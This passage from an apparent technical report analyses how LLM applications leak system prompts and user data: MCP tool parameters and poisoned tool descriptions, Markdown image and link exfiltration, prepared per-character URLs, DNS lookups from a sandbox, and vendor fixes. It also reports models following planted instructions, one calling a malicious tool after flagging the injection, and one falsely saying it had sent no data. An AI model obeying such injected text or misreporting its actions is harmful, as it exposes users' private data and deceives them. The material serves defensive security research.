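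A reviewer that sees one response at a time may also let through a short fragment that looks harmless on its own. The reviewer does better when it can judge whether a value belongs where the model put it. In Praetorian's case, a reviewer could have seen that the string in the email field wasn't an email address without decoding it.

A detector can miss most leaks when testers adapt the output to it, as *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) found with a content-safety reviewer. Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to rely solely on an LLM judge for any consequential decision.

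#### Canaries

A canary is a unique random string that the developer plants in the hidden text. If it turns up in a reply, a form field or a log, that text has leaked. Software can search for it exactly, and false alarms are very rare because the string has no reason to appear anywhere else. (Developers can also use canaries when they test a system before release.)

Few published studies measure how well canaries defend against prompt leaks, but the experiment by Serpa and colleagues is a useful stand-in because its secret string was in effect a canary. They counted a leak only when the exact string appeared in a response, so a simple search for it would have caught all 300 leaks. Even the leaks that involved translation contained the exact string, because a random string has no French equivalent and the model copies it unchanged.

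The researchers note that their scoring rule does not count partial, encoded or paraphrased leaks, and a canary search would miss those as well. An attacker who asks only about the refund limit, for example, may never receive the part of the prompt that contains the canary.

Extracting the prompt in pieces can also hide a canary from an output filter. If an attacker takes the prompt 100 characters at a time, a 16-character canary in a random position has a 15% chance of being split between two pieces. Using several canaries makes it less likely that all of them will be split.

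Encoding is a bigger problem, though developers can partly solve it for plain Base64. Base64 encodes text in three-byte groups, so a canary can start at only three positions within a group. The developer can encode the canary at each position, drop the few characters at the ends that depend on the neighbouring text, and search for all three results. This wouldn't help against a cipher that the attacker invented.

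#### Tests for random-looking strings

Another option is to look for the encoding itself. Encoded text tends to use many different characters about equally often, and software can measure this as entropy. If f is the share of the string that each character makes up, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ f log₂ f

Long English passages have an entropy of a little over 4 bits per character, while Base64, with its 64 characters, can reach 6. A Base64 string as long as the 136-character one in Praetorian's sample would usually stand out.

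Short strings are harder to judge. A string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n bits, so a random 16-character string scores at most 4 bits, no higher than ordinary English prose. A developer can set a lower threshold for short fields, but names and email addresses of that length often score above 3 bits, close to the scores of random strings.

Even with long strings, the test misses any leak that still looks like language, including translations, paraphrases, YAML and words with symbols between them. It also raises false alarms on legitimate strings that look random, such as order numbers, licence keys and tracking codes. Praetorian's target, for example, had a device-search field where a user might enter a serial number.

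## How do tool calls carry hidden text out?

Refusals and filters mostly deal with what the model shows the user. A model that can call tools also sends text to other software through the arguments of each call, and whoever runs that software can read it. In 2025, the security company HiddenLayer obtained Claude's system prompt by giving a tool that adds two numbers an extra parameter, with a name chosen to elicit the prompt.

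### What happens in a tool call

Suppose the helpdesk company that rents its ticket system to the router shop also writes the ticket tool's definition. The shop's application adds this definition to the model's input. When the model calls the tool, it writes a value (an argument) for each parameter in the definition. The application sends the arguments to the helpdesk company's software, often without showing them to the customer. The software opens the ticket and returns a result, which the application may add to the model's input.

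The helpdesk company never sees the model's input directly, but it chooses the tool's parameters, and the model can copy from any of the hidden text when it fills them in.

Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP client is the software a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools. People usually install servers on their own computers, according to *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025). The servers can still send what they receive over the internet. The client gets a list of tools from each server and passes their names, descriptions and parameters to the model.

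MCP doesn't limit the content or length of a tool description. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven frameworks for connecting models to MCP tools. All eleven passed descriptions to the model without checking them.

A client can use several servers at once, and their tools all end up in the same input. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) gives the length of the input that Cline, a coding assistant, sends with its Nth request:

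L_N = S_N + H_N + p_N

S_N is the system prompt, which includes manuals for the connected servers' tools. H_N is the conversation so far, and p_N is the latest user message or tool result. H_N grows with every turn, so a call late in a conversation can leak more than an early one, and what it leaks can include results from other companies' tools.

### A parameter named after the hidden text

HiddenLayer ran its first experiment on Claude Desktop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, describes it, the tool took two numbers and returned their sum, and its description was just "Add two numbers". The researchers gave it an extra parameter that the calculation didn't need and named it after the text they wanted. When the model called the tool, it filled in the parameter. Depending on the name, the researchers obtained:

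- the names of all available tools, including those on other servers;
- the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls in the session;
- the name of the model;
- the conversation up to that point;
- the model's reasoning;
- the system prompt.

This works because models have to infer from a parameter's name what belongs in it. Ordinary tools depend on this. For example, a parameter called "currency" hardly needs an explanation. A name that denotes hidden text therefore acts as an instruction to supply it, without any persuasive text from the attacker. The results for earlier tool calls support this. A short name produced only the addition tool's own history, while a long name that spelled out "every type of tool" produced the inputs or outputs of all of them.

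Pearcy had some evidence that the model wasn't making the text up. The reasoning in the argument was very similar to what Claude Desktop showed when the researchers turned on its reasoning display. The system prompt closely matched published versions, apart from some differences about the model's knowledge cut-off and the 2024 US presidential election. Pearcy thinks these are unpublished changes, which is plausible, though a comparison with older versions can't rule out small inventions.

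The post doesn't give a success rate, and it says the client's responses varied. This inconsistency would matter less to a malicious tool provider than to someone typing into a chat, because every user who calls the tool gives the provider another attempt.

HiddenLayer recommends that clients refuse to run tools with unused parameters. This would be hard, because an MCP client receives a tool's parameter list but not its code. The rule also wouldn't block a tool that forwards the stolen text to its owner, as one version of HiddenLayer's tool did, because such a tool uses the parameter. HiddenLayer's advice to search logs for parameters with revealing names is more practical, although an attacker could try less revealing names.

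### Fake functions in the user's message

Two weeks later, HiddenLayer extended the test to other models in *Beyond MCP* (McCauley, Kan and Bonner, 2025). This time the researchers typed the definition of a nonexistent function into the user's message instead of building a tool. In the tests through the models' programming interfaces (APIs), they also told the model to call the function. At least in the GPT-4o test, the parameter for the system prompt came with a short description of what to put there, so the parameter's name wasn't the model's only cue.

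| Model or product | Where the parameter was | What came out | Did the model call the function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Real MCP tool | System prompt, conversation, reasoning, tool list and history, model name | Yes |
| GPT-4o, API | Fake function | System prompt and tool definition | No, it wrote the call in its reply |
| Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B, API | Fake function | System prompt and tool definition | Tried to |
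| DeepSeek V3, API | Fake function | System prompt and tool definition | Tried to |
| Claude desktop app (Opus 4) | Fake function | Built-in system prompt | Not reported |
| ChatGPT desktop app (GPT-4o, o4-mini) | Fake function | Built-in system prompt | Not reported |
| Cursor (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4) | Fake function | Built-in system prompt | Not reported |

The API tests are the better evidence, because HiddenLayer wrote the system prompt, for an invented bank, and so knew what it contained. The models also copied out the definition of the bank's balance-checking tool, which the developer supplies separately and may not consider part of the prompt. But the bank's prompt didn't tell the model to keep anything secret, so this was an easy test. The post reports that the full prompts also leaked from the desktop apps and Cursor, but it gives neither the number of attempts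 nor a comparison with a true copy.

GPT-4o didn't call the fake function, and HiddenLayer thinks this is because OpenAI blocks calls to functions that the developer hasn't defined. The system prompt still leaked because the model wrote the whole call as text in its reply, but an interface that replaces replies with a template would have hidden it. The fake functions therefore show that models from several companies will copy hidden text into a parameter, but not that the text can get out of a locked-down interface, where the attacker still needs a real tool or field whose contents he can read.

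### Instructions in a tool's description

*How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* describes an earlier attack that relied on persuasion, using a malicious tool that the security company Trail of Bits built in April 2025. The tool posed as a spellchecker and compliance check, and its description instructed the model to send it the entire conversation as soon as the words "thank you" appeared. The client loads descriptions when it connects to a server, so the instruction was in place before the user typed anything. A user who thanked the assistant during a normal chat would send the server everything up to then.

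An attacker could also choose a trigger that selects for valuable conversations, such as a number formatted like a bank account number. The tool would then run rarely, making it harder to notice.

The Trail of Bits tool description is long and insistent. It claims that compliance and internal auditing require the tool, repeats its demands and forbids exceptions, so anyone who read it would probably be suspicious. HiddenLayer's parameter gives a reviewer much less to notice, but it only collects text when the model already has a reason to call the tool, whereas the Trail of Bits description creates that reason. An attacker could use both.

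When a parameter's name doesn't indicate what to write in it, the attacker has to put instructions in the tool's description. A demonstration by Invariant Labs, which Willison reproduces in simplified form, also used an addition tool with an extra parameter, but named the parameter "sidenote". The description therefore had to tell the model to read a private settings file and put the contents there.

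### Why restricting the chat doesn't help

A template controls what the customer reads, but the application sends the arguments to the tool separately. If the helpdesk company added a parameter for the conversation to its ticket tool, the router shop's customer would still see the usual notice that his ticket was ready, but the company might receive the refund limit and the staff note about him. An output filter wouldn't help unless the developer also applied it to tool calls.

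A model's chat output can contradict its actions. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, described below, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5. In a locked-down interface, a template would have hidden the warning, but the call would still have gone through.

### Files, logs, memory and search queries

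Some tools only store text or pass it on. The model leaks hidden text to them in the same way, through an argument, but the reader is whoever can open the place where the text ends up. (The web forms that Li's agents typed into are another example.)

HiddenLayer edited the description of its addition tool to instruct the model to write a file if the user declined the calculation. When the user declined, the model wrote the file using a different server's tool, and the client didn't ask for permission. The file was harmless and nobody outside read it, so this demonstrates a write primitive but not a channel for carrying hidden text out.

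*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients in November 2025. One malicious tool was described as having to run before any other. It took the user's prompt and the name and description of the tool about to run, then added them to a log file. Cursor ran it automatically and logged the user's requests. Four clients blocked it, and the results for Claude Desktop and Langflow were mixed. The researchers attribute such differences to the clients, but the models may also have contributed, because Cursor ran several models while most of the others ran Claude Sonnet 4.5.

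*Memory.* Some assistants save notes for later conversations. Hidden text in such a note could come out in a later reply, possibly to a different user if several people share the memory. The published evidence mostly concerns attacks that plant instructions in the memory instead. Shaikh and Montaruli found that attacks they class as memory poisoning succeeded 11.5% of the time, but they counted calls made for the attacker, not hidden text read back from memory.

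*Search queries.* The nearest documented case is Praetorian's device search, where the testers read part of the system prompt in the search field. If the model sent a query like that to an outside search engine, the search engine's operator would receive the text. There doesn't seem to be a published case of a system prompt leaking that way.

A malicious server can use a legitimate messaging tool to send the text to an attacker, without receiving the text itself. In another Invariant Labs demonstration, which Willison also describes, a user had connected an assistant to his WhatsApp account and to a server that offered a fact of the day. After the user approved the fact tool, its server replaced the tool's description with instructions for the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages and add the user's message history to them. The legitimate WhatsApp tool then sent the history to the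 attacker's phone number.

### Do users see the arguments before they are sent?

The first version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The July 2026 revision, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), keeps this recommendation as a "SHOULD", which in technical standards is weaker than a "MUST".

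Other parts of MCP's security guidance have changed. Model Context Protocol (2025) added a page of security best practices in June 2025, and Model Context Protocol lists stricter authorization among its July 2026 changes. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, also from Model Context Protocol, requires clients that offer one-click server installation to show the exact command without truncating it. No equivalent rule covers tool arguments, which can contain an entire conversation.

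The July 2026 revision also lets a server mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into the header of the web request, where proxies and other machines along the route can read it. The specification advises against marking parameters meant for passwords or personal data, but this doesn't help if the model puts hidden text in a parameter meant for something harmless, such as a region.

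Clients often make tool-call arguments hard to see. Huang and colleagues rated parameter visibility as high in Cline, partial in Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, and low in Cursor and Langflow. Even Cline's rating seems generous, because the same paper reports that users of Cline and Claude Desktop had to scroll sideways to see complete values. Most of a system prompt would be off the screen. The WhatsApp attack exploited this in Cursor by putting a long run of spaces before the stolen text.

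By August 2026, Cursor's approval prompt had stopped showing the arguments of MCP tool calls. In *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, a thread on the company's forum, users complained that the prompt lacked the arrow for viewing arguments that Cursor's documentation describes. A reply in another thread, *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, confirmed that the arguments were missing and blamed a recent change to the display. The omission was apparently a bug rather than a deliberate change.

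Framework makers have mostly said that the problem isn't theirs. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on what the server supplies, and Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. In response to a report about tools that change after approval, the maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the host application should protect against this by reviewing tool calls. If the application leaves that review to its users, they need to be able to see the calls' arguments.

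If the user is the attacker, showing the arguments also lets him read hidden text in the approval prompt, just as Praetorian's testers read it in the form.

### Do current models still comply?

No one appears to have published a test of HiddenLayer's parameter names on 2026 models. The closest evidence is Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment of July 2026, which combined 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 setups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain API). Each run gave the model a harmless task, a legitimate server and a malicious one, with a secret planted in a file. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model made a call aimed at the attacker's address, read a planted file as instructed, or broke a rule about which tools it could use.

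The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result, but the rate depended heavily on the model. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous generation, was 14.5%, so Anthropic's newer models seem much harder to attack this way.

The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in only 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. That figure probably underestimates real leaks. In another 1,067 runs, the model called a tool on the malicious server itself, which recorded the call but didn't forward anything. A real attacker who ran that server would already have the call's arguments. Some of those calls may not have contained the secret, though, since a call only had to include the attacker's address to count.

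The low rates for the newest Claude models may not carry over to HiddenLayer's method. Most of the 45 attacks put explicit instructions in a tool's description, and the model often had to open a file and send its contents to an unfamiliar address, which looks suspicious. HiddenLayer's method uses a tool parameter to request the system prompt, which is already in the model's input, so the model has less reason to refuse. The "parameter binding" class, whose name sounds closest to HiddenLayer's method, had the highest success rate, at 51.9%, but it appears to consist of a single attack, so that figure is weak evidence.

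## How does hidden text reach someone outside the conversation?

Unlike a tool provider, an attacker who has only planted instructions in a review, a web page or an email receives nothing directly from the application. To receive text written in the customer's session, she needs some software to send it to a computer she controls.

Hidden text usually reaches someone outside the conversation through a web address. An address can end in extra text, such as a search term. Software that opens an address sends the whole address to the server, and servers commonly log it, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. So the attacker has to get the model to write hidden text into an address on the attacker's server, and then some program has to open that address.

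### How an image carries text out

Many chat applications let the model format its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. A Markdown image reference contains the address of an image file. When the application renders the reference as part of a web page, the browser fetches the file to display it.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used this in 2023 against Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that could read the web page the user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, describes the steps:

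1. An attacker leaves instructions on a web page, for example in a comment or an advertisement.
2. The user opens the page and chats with the assistant, which reads the instructions along with everything else on the page.
3. The model writes an image reference into its reply. The address is on the attacker's server and ends with an encoded summary of the page and the conversation.
4. The browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the data in her server's log.

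The user doesn't click anything. Rehberger instructed the model to announce the injection at once and write the image two turns later, to show how fully an attacker controls the assistant. A real attacker would leave out the announcement. The image can also be practically invisible. Roman Samoilenko, who described the same route in ChatGPT in April 2023, used a single-pixel image, according to Willison.

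Rehberger's test leaked a secret from the web page. Most later cases also leaked users' data, such as emails, files and source code, rather than system prompts. The channel can carry either, because the browser sends whatever text the model put in the address, so the attackers' interests better explain the pattern. Someone who wants a public assistant's system prompt can open the assistant and try to extract it himself, but he can't open a stranger's mailbox.

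Template replies block this route in the chat window because the model's Markdown never reaches the window. But if the router shop's ticket system rendered summaries as Markdown, an image reference in a summary would leak the text it carried as soon as an employee opened the ticket.

### Links and link previews

A link can carry the same data, but the browser opens it only when the user clicks. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a case where the assistant in the messaging app Slack showed a link inviting the user to log in again. The link's address contained the user's private API key, and clicking it sent the key to the attacker.

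Slack, Discord, Telegram and similar apps fetch the addresses in a message to show a link preview with a title and a picture. Willison (2024) pointed out that a chatbot that posts an attacker's link in such an app can therefore leak data without the user clicking anything. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, was exposed in this way on Telegram with its default settings.

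Developers can switch off link previews for OpenClaw's Telegram messages and for messages that an app posts to Slack, but they may not realise that the messaging app fetches links. Messaging apps show previews by default, a setting that dates from when people wrote the messages.

### What the first fixes did

Rehberger reported the image leak to several vendors, who fixed it in different ways.

| Product | Reported | Fix confirmed | What changed |
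|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | Browser loads images only from four Bing domains |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | Image loads only after the user clicks "Show Image" |
| ChatGPT | Early April 2023 | December 2023, in part | Web app asks an OpenAI server whether the image's address is safe |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | 12 June 2024 | Images no longer load, or only from trusted domains |

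Microsoft used a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser to say which domains it may load images and other content from. The browser enforces the list, so it makes no difference what the model writes. (Rehberger could only see the policy from outside, and Microsoft may have changed other things too.)

Anthropic in effect turned images into links. Rehberger writes in *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (Embrace The Red) that this fix is imperfect but stops the automatic leak.

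OpenAI at first declined to fix the problem. In December 2023 it added a check on image addresses, but only in the web app, so the iPhone app still leaked. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria for a safe address. Rehberger prepared 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that nine passed the check, and he used two of them to send himself the word "hi". The same idea later worked on a much larger scale.

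Accounts of the GitHub fix differ. Rehberger thought Copilot Chat had stopped rendering Markdown images altogether (Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*), but Willison says GitHub disabled only images from untrusted domains (*GitHub Copilot Chat*). The difference matters because a list of trusted domains can fail in ways that a ban on images can't.

Amazon went further than any of these vendors with its business assistant, Amazon Q. According to Willison, in January 2024 it stopped the assistant from outputting any links. This also protects users who would have clicked one, but they lose a useful feature.

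### Permitted domains that pass the text on

A list of permitted domains works only if the attacker can't receive data through any domain on it. Two early lists failed within weeks of each other, as Willison recorded at the time. One was for Google's chatbot Bard, which loaded images only from Google's domains. But Google lets anyone run small programs on one of those domains, and these programs can log the requests they receive. Google said it had fixed the reported problem by November 2023.

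Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses, permitted every address on CloudFront, a hosting service anyone can use. Researchers reported this on 29 November 2023, and Writer replied on 5 December that it didn't consider this a security issue. The leak had apparently stopped working by 18 December.

*SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, another security company, describes how the same weakness still let data leak from the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which can read an employee's emails, calendar and files. The attack got past two defences.

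Microsoft converted any web-page code in a reply to harmless plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

The content security policy should still have blocked a request to the attacker's server. But the policy permitted Bing, and Bing has a search-by-image feature that fetches a picture from any address the user supplies. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the subject line of an email in the address. The policy didn't apply to the second request, which came from Bing's servers instead of the browser. (Microsoft's 2023 list for Bing Chat also included Bing's main domain. Whether the same detour would have worked there is unclear.)

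Microsoft has patched SearchLeak. It assigned the flaw a public identifier on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, The Next Web reports. Varonis advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches outside addresses as a possible leak. OpenAI similarly notes that a link to a trusted site can immediately redirect the browser to another site.

### Prepared addresses

#### GitHub's image proxy

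GitHub had a more careful arrangement for images. It fetches outside images through a proxy, a server that makes requests on the browser's behalf. When someone publishes a page with an outside image at address u, GitHub replaces u with an address on the proxy that includes a signature:

s = HMAC(k, u)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code, used here as the signature, from a message and a secret key. Only GitHub has the key k. When the browser requests the image, the proxy checks the signature and fetches u only if the signature is valid. If a model adds stolen data to u, the signature no longer matches, and the model can't compute a new one without k.

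*CamoLeak* describes how a Legit Security researcher got around GitHub's signing of image addresses in June 2025 without breaking the signature. He prepared one image address for each letter and symbol and had GitHub sign them all in the usual way. He then put the signed list, with instructions, in an invisible comment on a proposed code change. When another user asked Copilot Chat about the change, the model spelled out private text as a row of transparent images, and the researcher's server received one request per character.

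His demonstration recovered the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. GitHub turned off image rendering in Copilot Chat completely and reported the problem fixed as of 14 August. (The flaw Rehberger reported in 2024 concerned Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code, while this one was on GitHub's website, which may be why images were still loading there.)

#### ZombieAgent

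Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the same trick against ChatGPT. Earlier attacks had made ChatGPT add data to the end of an attacker's URL and open it. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it had received them.

Radware, a security company, therefore supplied all the addresses in advance. The attacker sends the user an email that contains one address for every letter, every digit and the space. Later, the user asks ChatGPT to do something with his Gmail account. ChatGPT reads the email, finds the data the attacker wants, and opens the addresses that spell it out. ChatGPT never composes an address, so the rule does not block these requests.

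Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also numbered the addresses by position. Each position needs 26 addresses for letters and 10 for digits, so a block of ten characters needs 360. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so nothing on the user's device could have blocked them.

Radware made the leak permanent by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking the memory feature in any chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read the planted instructions from its memory first and then open the attacker's email.

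Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and the company that handles such reports for OpenAI reproduced it four days later. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. Radware doesn't describe the fix, but according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Radware's ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*), OpenAI limited which links from emails ChatGPT may open.

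#### OpenAI's list of public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI published a stricter rule. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's data. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT has to try another site or warn the user before opening it.

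The rule blocks the original attack because an address with stolen data at the end won't be in the index. It would also have stopped ZombieAgent's addresses, unless the attacker had published them where the crawler would find them. But the choice of which public addresses to open can still convey information. An attacker with a blog of 36 indexed pages can assign a letter or digit to each page and have the model open them in the order that spells out the hidden text. With more pages to choose from, each request would carry more information.

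Rehberger raises this objection in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, and says that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it. He suggests stopping the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, either by blocking the second request or by caching the first response. The CamoLeak researcher defeated that kind of caching by adding a random number to each address, but OpenAI's rule should prevent this because the altered address wouldn't be in the index. The attacker would then need several indexed pages for each letter, which is more work but still possible.

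Rehberger also doubts that every team at OpenAI will use the new check, since the Mac and iPhone apps once lacked the earlier one. But OpenAI seems to be extending it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the new check also covers the Atlas browser and Deep Research searches.

### Requests that no check covered

#### Reprompt

Varonis' *Reprompt* reports that Microsoft's Copilot Personal removed sensitive data from web addresses before opening them, but only for the first request. The researchers had Copilot perform every action twice. In one test, the check removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt, but the phrase went through on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft skipped the later checks for speed.

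The attack began when the user clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing a prewritten prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. Copilot then sent requests to the attacker's server. The server returned a new question each time, such as where the user lived, and Copilot put the answer in its next request. Because these questions came later from the server, the opening prompt didn't reveal what the attacker would take. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab.

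When Varonis published the attack in January 2026, Microsoft had already fixed it, The Hacker News reported. The attack didn't affect the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but five months later SearchLeak did, starting from the same kind of link.

#### Name lookups from ChatGPT's sandbox

ChatGPT can write and run code in a sandbox, a computer that OpenAI had blocked from connecting to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox could still look up domain names.

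The domain name system (DNS) translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use to connect. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for every name under it. When a program looks up one of these names, other DNS servers forward the query until it reaches the owner's server. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore have code in the sandbox look up a name that begins with encoded text, which her server then receives. The sandbox never has to connect to her server directly. Names are short, so the code splits longer texts across several lookups, and the attacker reassembles them.

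The answers to the lookups could carry commands back into the sandbox, so the route worked in both directions.

The user had to paste in a malicious prompt or open a malicious GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build). In Check Point's demonstration, a GPT posing as a personal doctor sent out a patient's name and its assessment of his lab results. When asked, ChatGPT told the user it hadn't sent the data anywhere. According to Check Point, the model treated the sandbox as sealed, so it didn't classify what it was doing as a transfer. If so, training the model to refuse transfers wouldn't have helped much.

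OpenAI told Check Point it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone did. That seems the safer wording, because the leak left so little trace.

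#### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's workplace software, which includes the Jira ticket system and the Confluence document store. It has a tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that this tool had no protection against addresses the model composed itself. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise his Jira tickets. Rovo sent tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's site without asking for approval.

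Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for their whole organisation, but this didn't stop the leak because the setting left in place the tool for opening search results. Rovo also rendered Markdown images, three years after Microsoft had restricted them in Bing Chat.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number but then didn't respond to follow-ups for more than two months. PromptArmor published while Rovo was still vulnerable, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no confirmed fix as of August 2026.

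Atlassian did fix RovoBlast, a separate flaw that Varonis published on 7 August. The attack started with a crafted link and used Rovo's browsing agent to send data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. Neither research report mentions an attack on a real organisation.

### Do vendors accept that this is a vulnerability?

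In October 2025, the security company Checkmarx reported a leak through images in Microsoft's Copilot Chat and a leak through links in Google's Gemini. Both vendors declined to fix the leaks. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* includes their full replies.

In the Copilot Chat demonstration, an image request carried an API key from a developer's working environment to the researchers' server. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November, saying the behaviour didn't meet its definition of a vulnerability. It argued that the attack required the user to take several non-default actions and didn't reproduce reliably, and that the product displayed warnings. Microsoft also assumes that developers review and trust the code they choose to run.

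Gemini doesn't render outside images, so Checkmarx used a link that the user had to click. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug. Google removes links it knows to be malicious, but a newly registered domain won't be on its list.

Google's position is easier to defend, because an assistant that searches the web has to show links, and users decide whether to click them. But that decision is poorly informed, since users see the link's label and probably won't read the data at the end of a long address. Checkmarx calls Google's answer acceptable but thinks users should get a warning.

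Microsoft's reply is less convincing because it doesn't explain why the application should fetch images from any server named in the model's output. Its objections are mostly about how an attacker's instructions would get into Copilot Chat and whether they would work reliably. Those are fair points about severity, and Checkmarx concedes that getting the agent to read a malicious page can be complicated. But Microsoft had closed the image route in Bing Chat two years earlier, and it later rated SearchLeak, which also relied on an image, as critical.

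### Controlling outbound traffic

A developer who can't count on the model or the vendor can restrict where requests may go, but requests come from several places, and each needs its own restriction. A content security policy controls only requests from the user's browser. ZombieAgent's requests came from OpenAI's servers, link previews come from the messaging service, and the last request in SearchLeak came from Bing. Each restriction has to cover DNS lookups as well as web connections.

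This is manageable for an application with a narrow job. The router shop's assistant needs to reach only the help articles and the ticket system, so the shop can block all its other network connections. The shop can also set its web pages to load images only from its own server. The woman who planted instructions in the review could still get the model to write an address, but no software under the shop's control would open it. The shop's settings don't apply to the helpdesk company's ticket pages, so the shop would have to ask the company whether those pages load outside images.

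A general assistant that browses the web can't work with such a short list of allowed sites. OpenAI also warns that strict lists cause frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings without reading them. Checking individual addresses is a compromise, but hidden text can still leak through the choice of which public pages the assistant loads.

Companies that buy a finished assistant often can't see which tools make requests, as Rovo's web-search setting showed. The Hacker News recommends reviewing who can use Rovo and tightening its access to documents and connected services. These steps limit what an attacker can send through the channel but don't close it.

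## How much does a narrower output reduce the leak?

Praetorian's testers read a system prompt through a form field, about 100 characters at a time. A developer who learns of such a leak will probably try to limit the field by shortening it, checking its format or replacing it with a menu. How much this helps depends on how many different outputs the attacker can still tell apart.

### The output as a channel

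The general problem predates LLMs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program can encode data in the bill that the owner must receive. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take "more far-reaching measures". His solution was to let the customer determine the bill, so the program couldn't influence it.

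A template reply resembles Lampson's restricted bill. The user has to receive some reply, and if the model's output determines which one, the choice can carry hidden text. Lampson was worried about a malicious program. An LLM needn't be malicious, but an attacker may be able to instruct it, and a reply can carry the same amount of information either way.

Li and colleagues, whose ExtraHerO attack got agents to type their instructions into a web page, write what the attacker sees as

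y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here θ is the system prompt, x is the query, and f is whatever the application does to the model's output before the attacker sees it. In a simple chatbot, f changes nothing and y is the full reply. In a locked-down interface, f discards most of the output, but y still has to include everything the attacker can read. In Praetorian's case, y included both the chat reply, which was one of a few templates, and the form on the testers' screen.

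Suppose y can take k different values. After N requests, the attacker has seen one of at most k^N possible sequences of responses, so he can't tell apart more than k^N system prompts. This is true even if he adapts each query to the earlier responses, because those responses are already part of the sequence. If the prompt could be any of 2^H equally likely texts, he needs k^N to be at least 2^H to be sure of identifying it, which gives

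N ≥ H / log₂ k

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The attacker is missing H bits, and each response conveys at most log₂ k of them. This limit is the channel capacity.

The formula doesn't depend on the model, which is useful because nobody can reliably predict what a manipulated model will write. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) relies on this independence when it proposes using ordinary code to map the model's output onto a fixed set of values. A message can then leak at most the logarithm of the size of that set, however cleverly an attacker instructs the model.

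### A worked example

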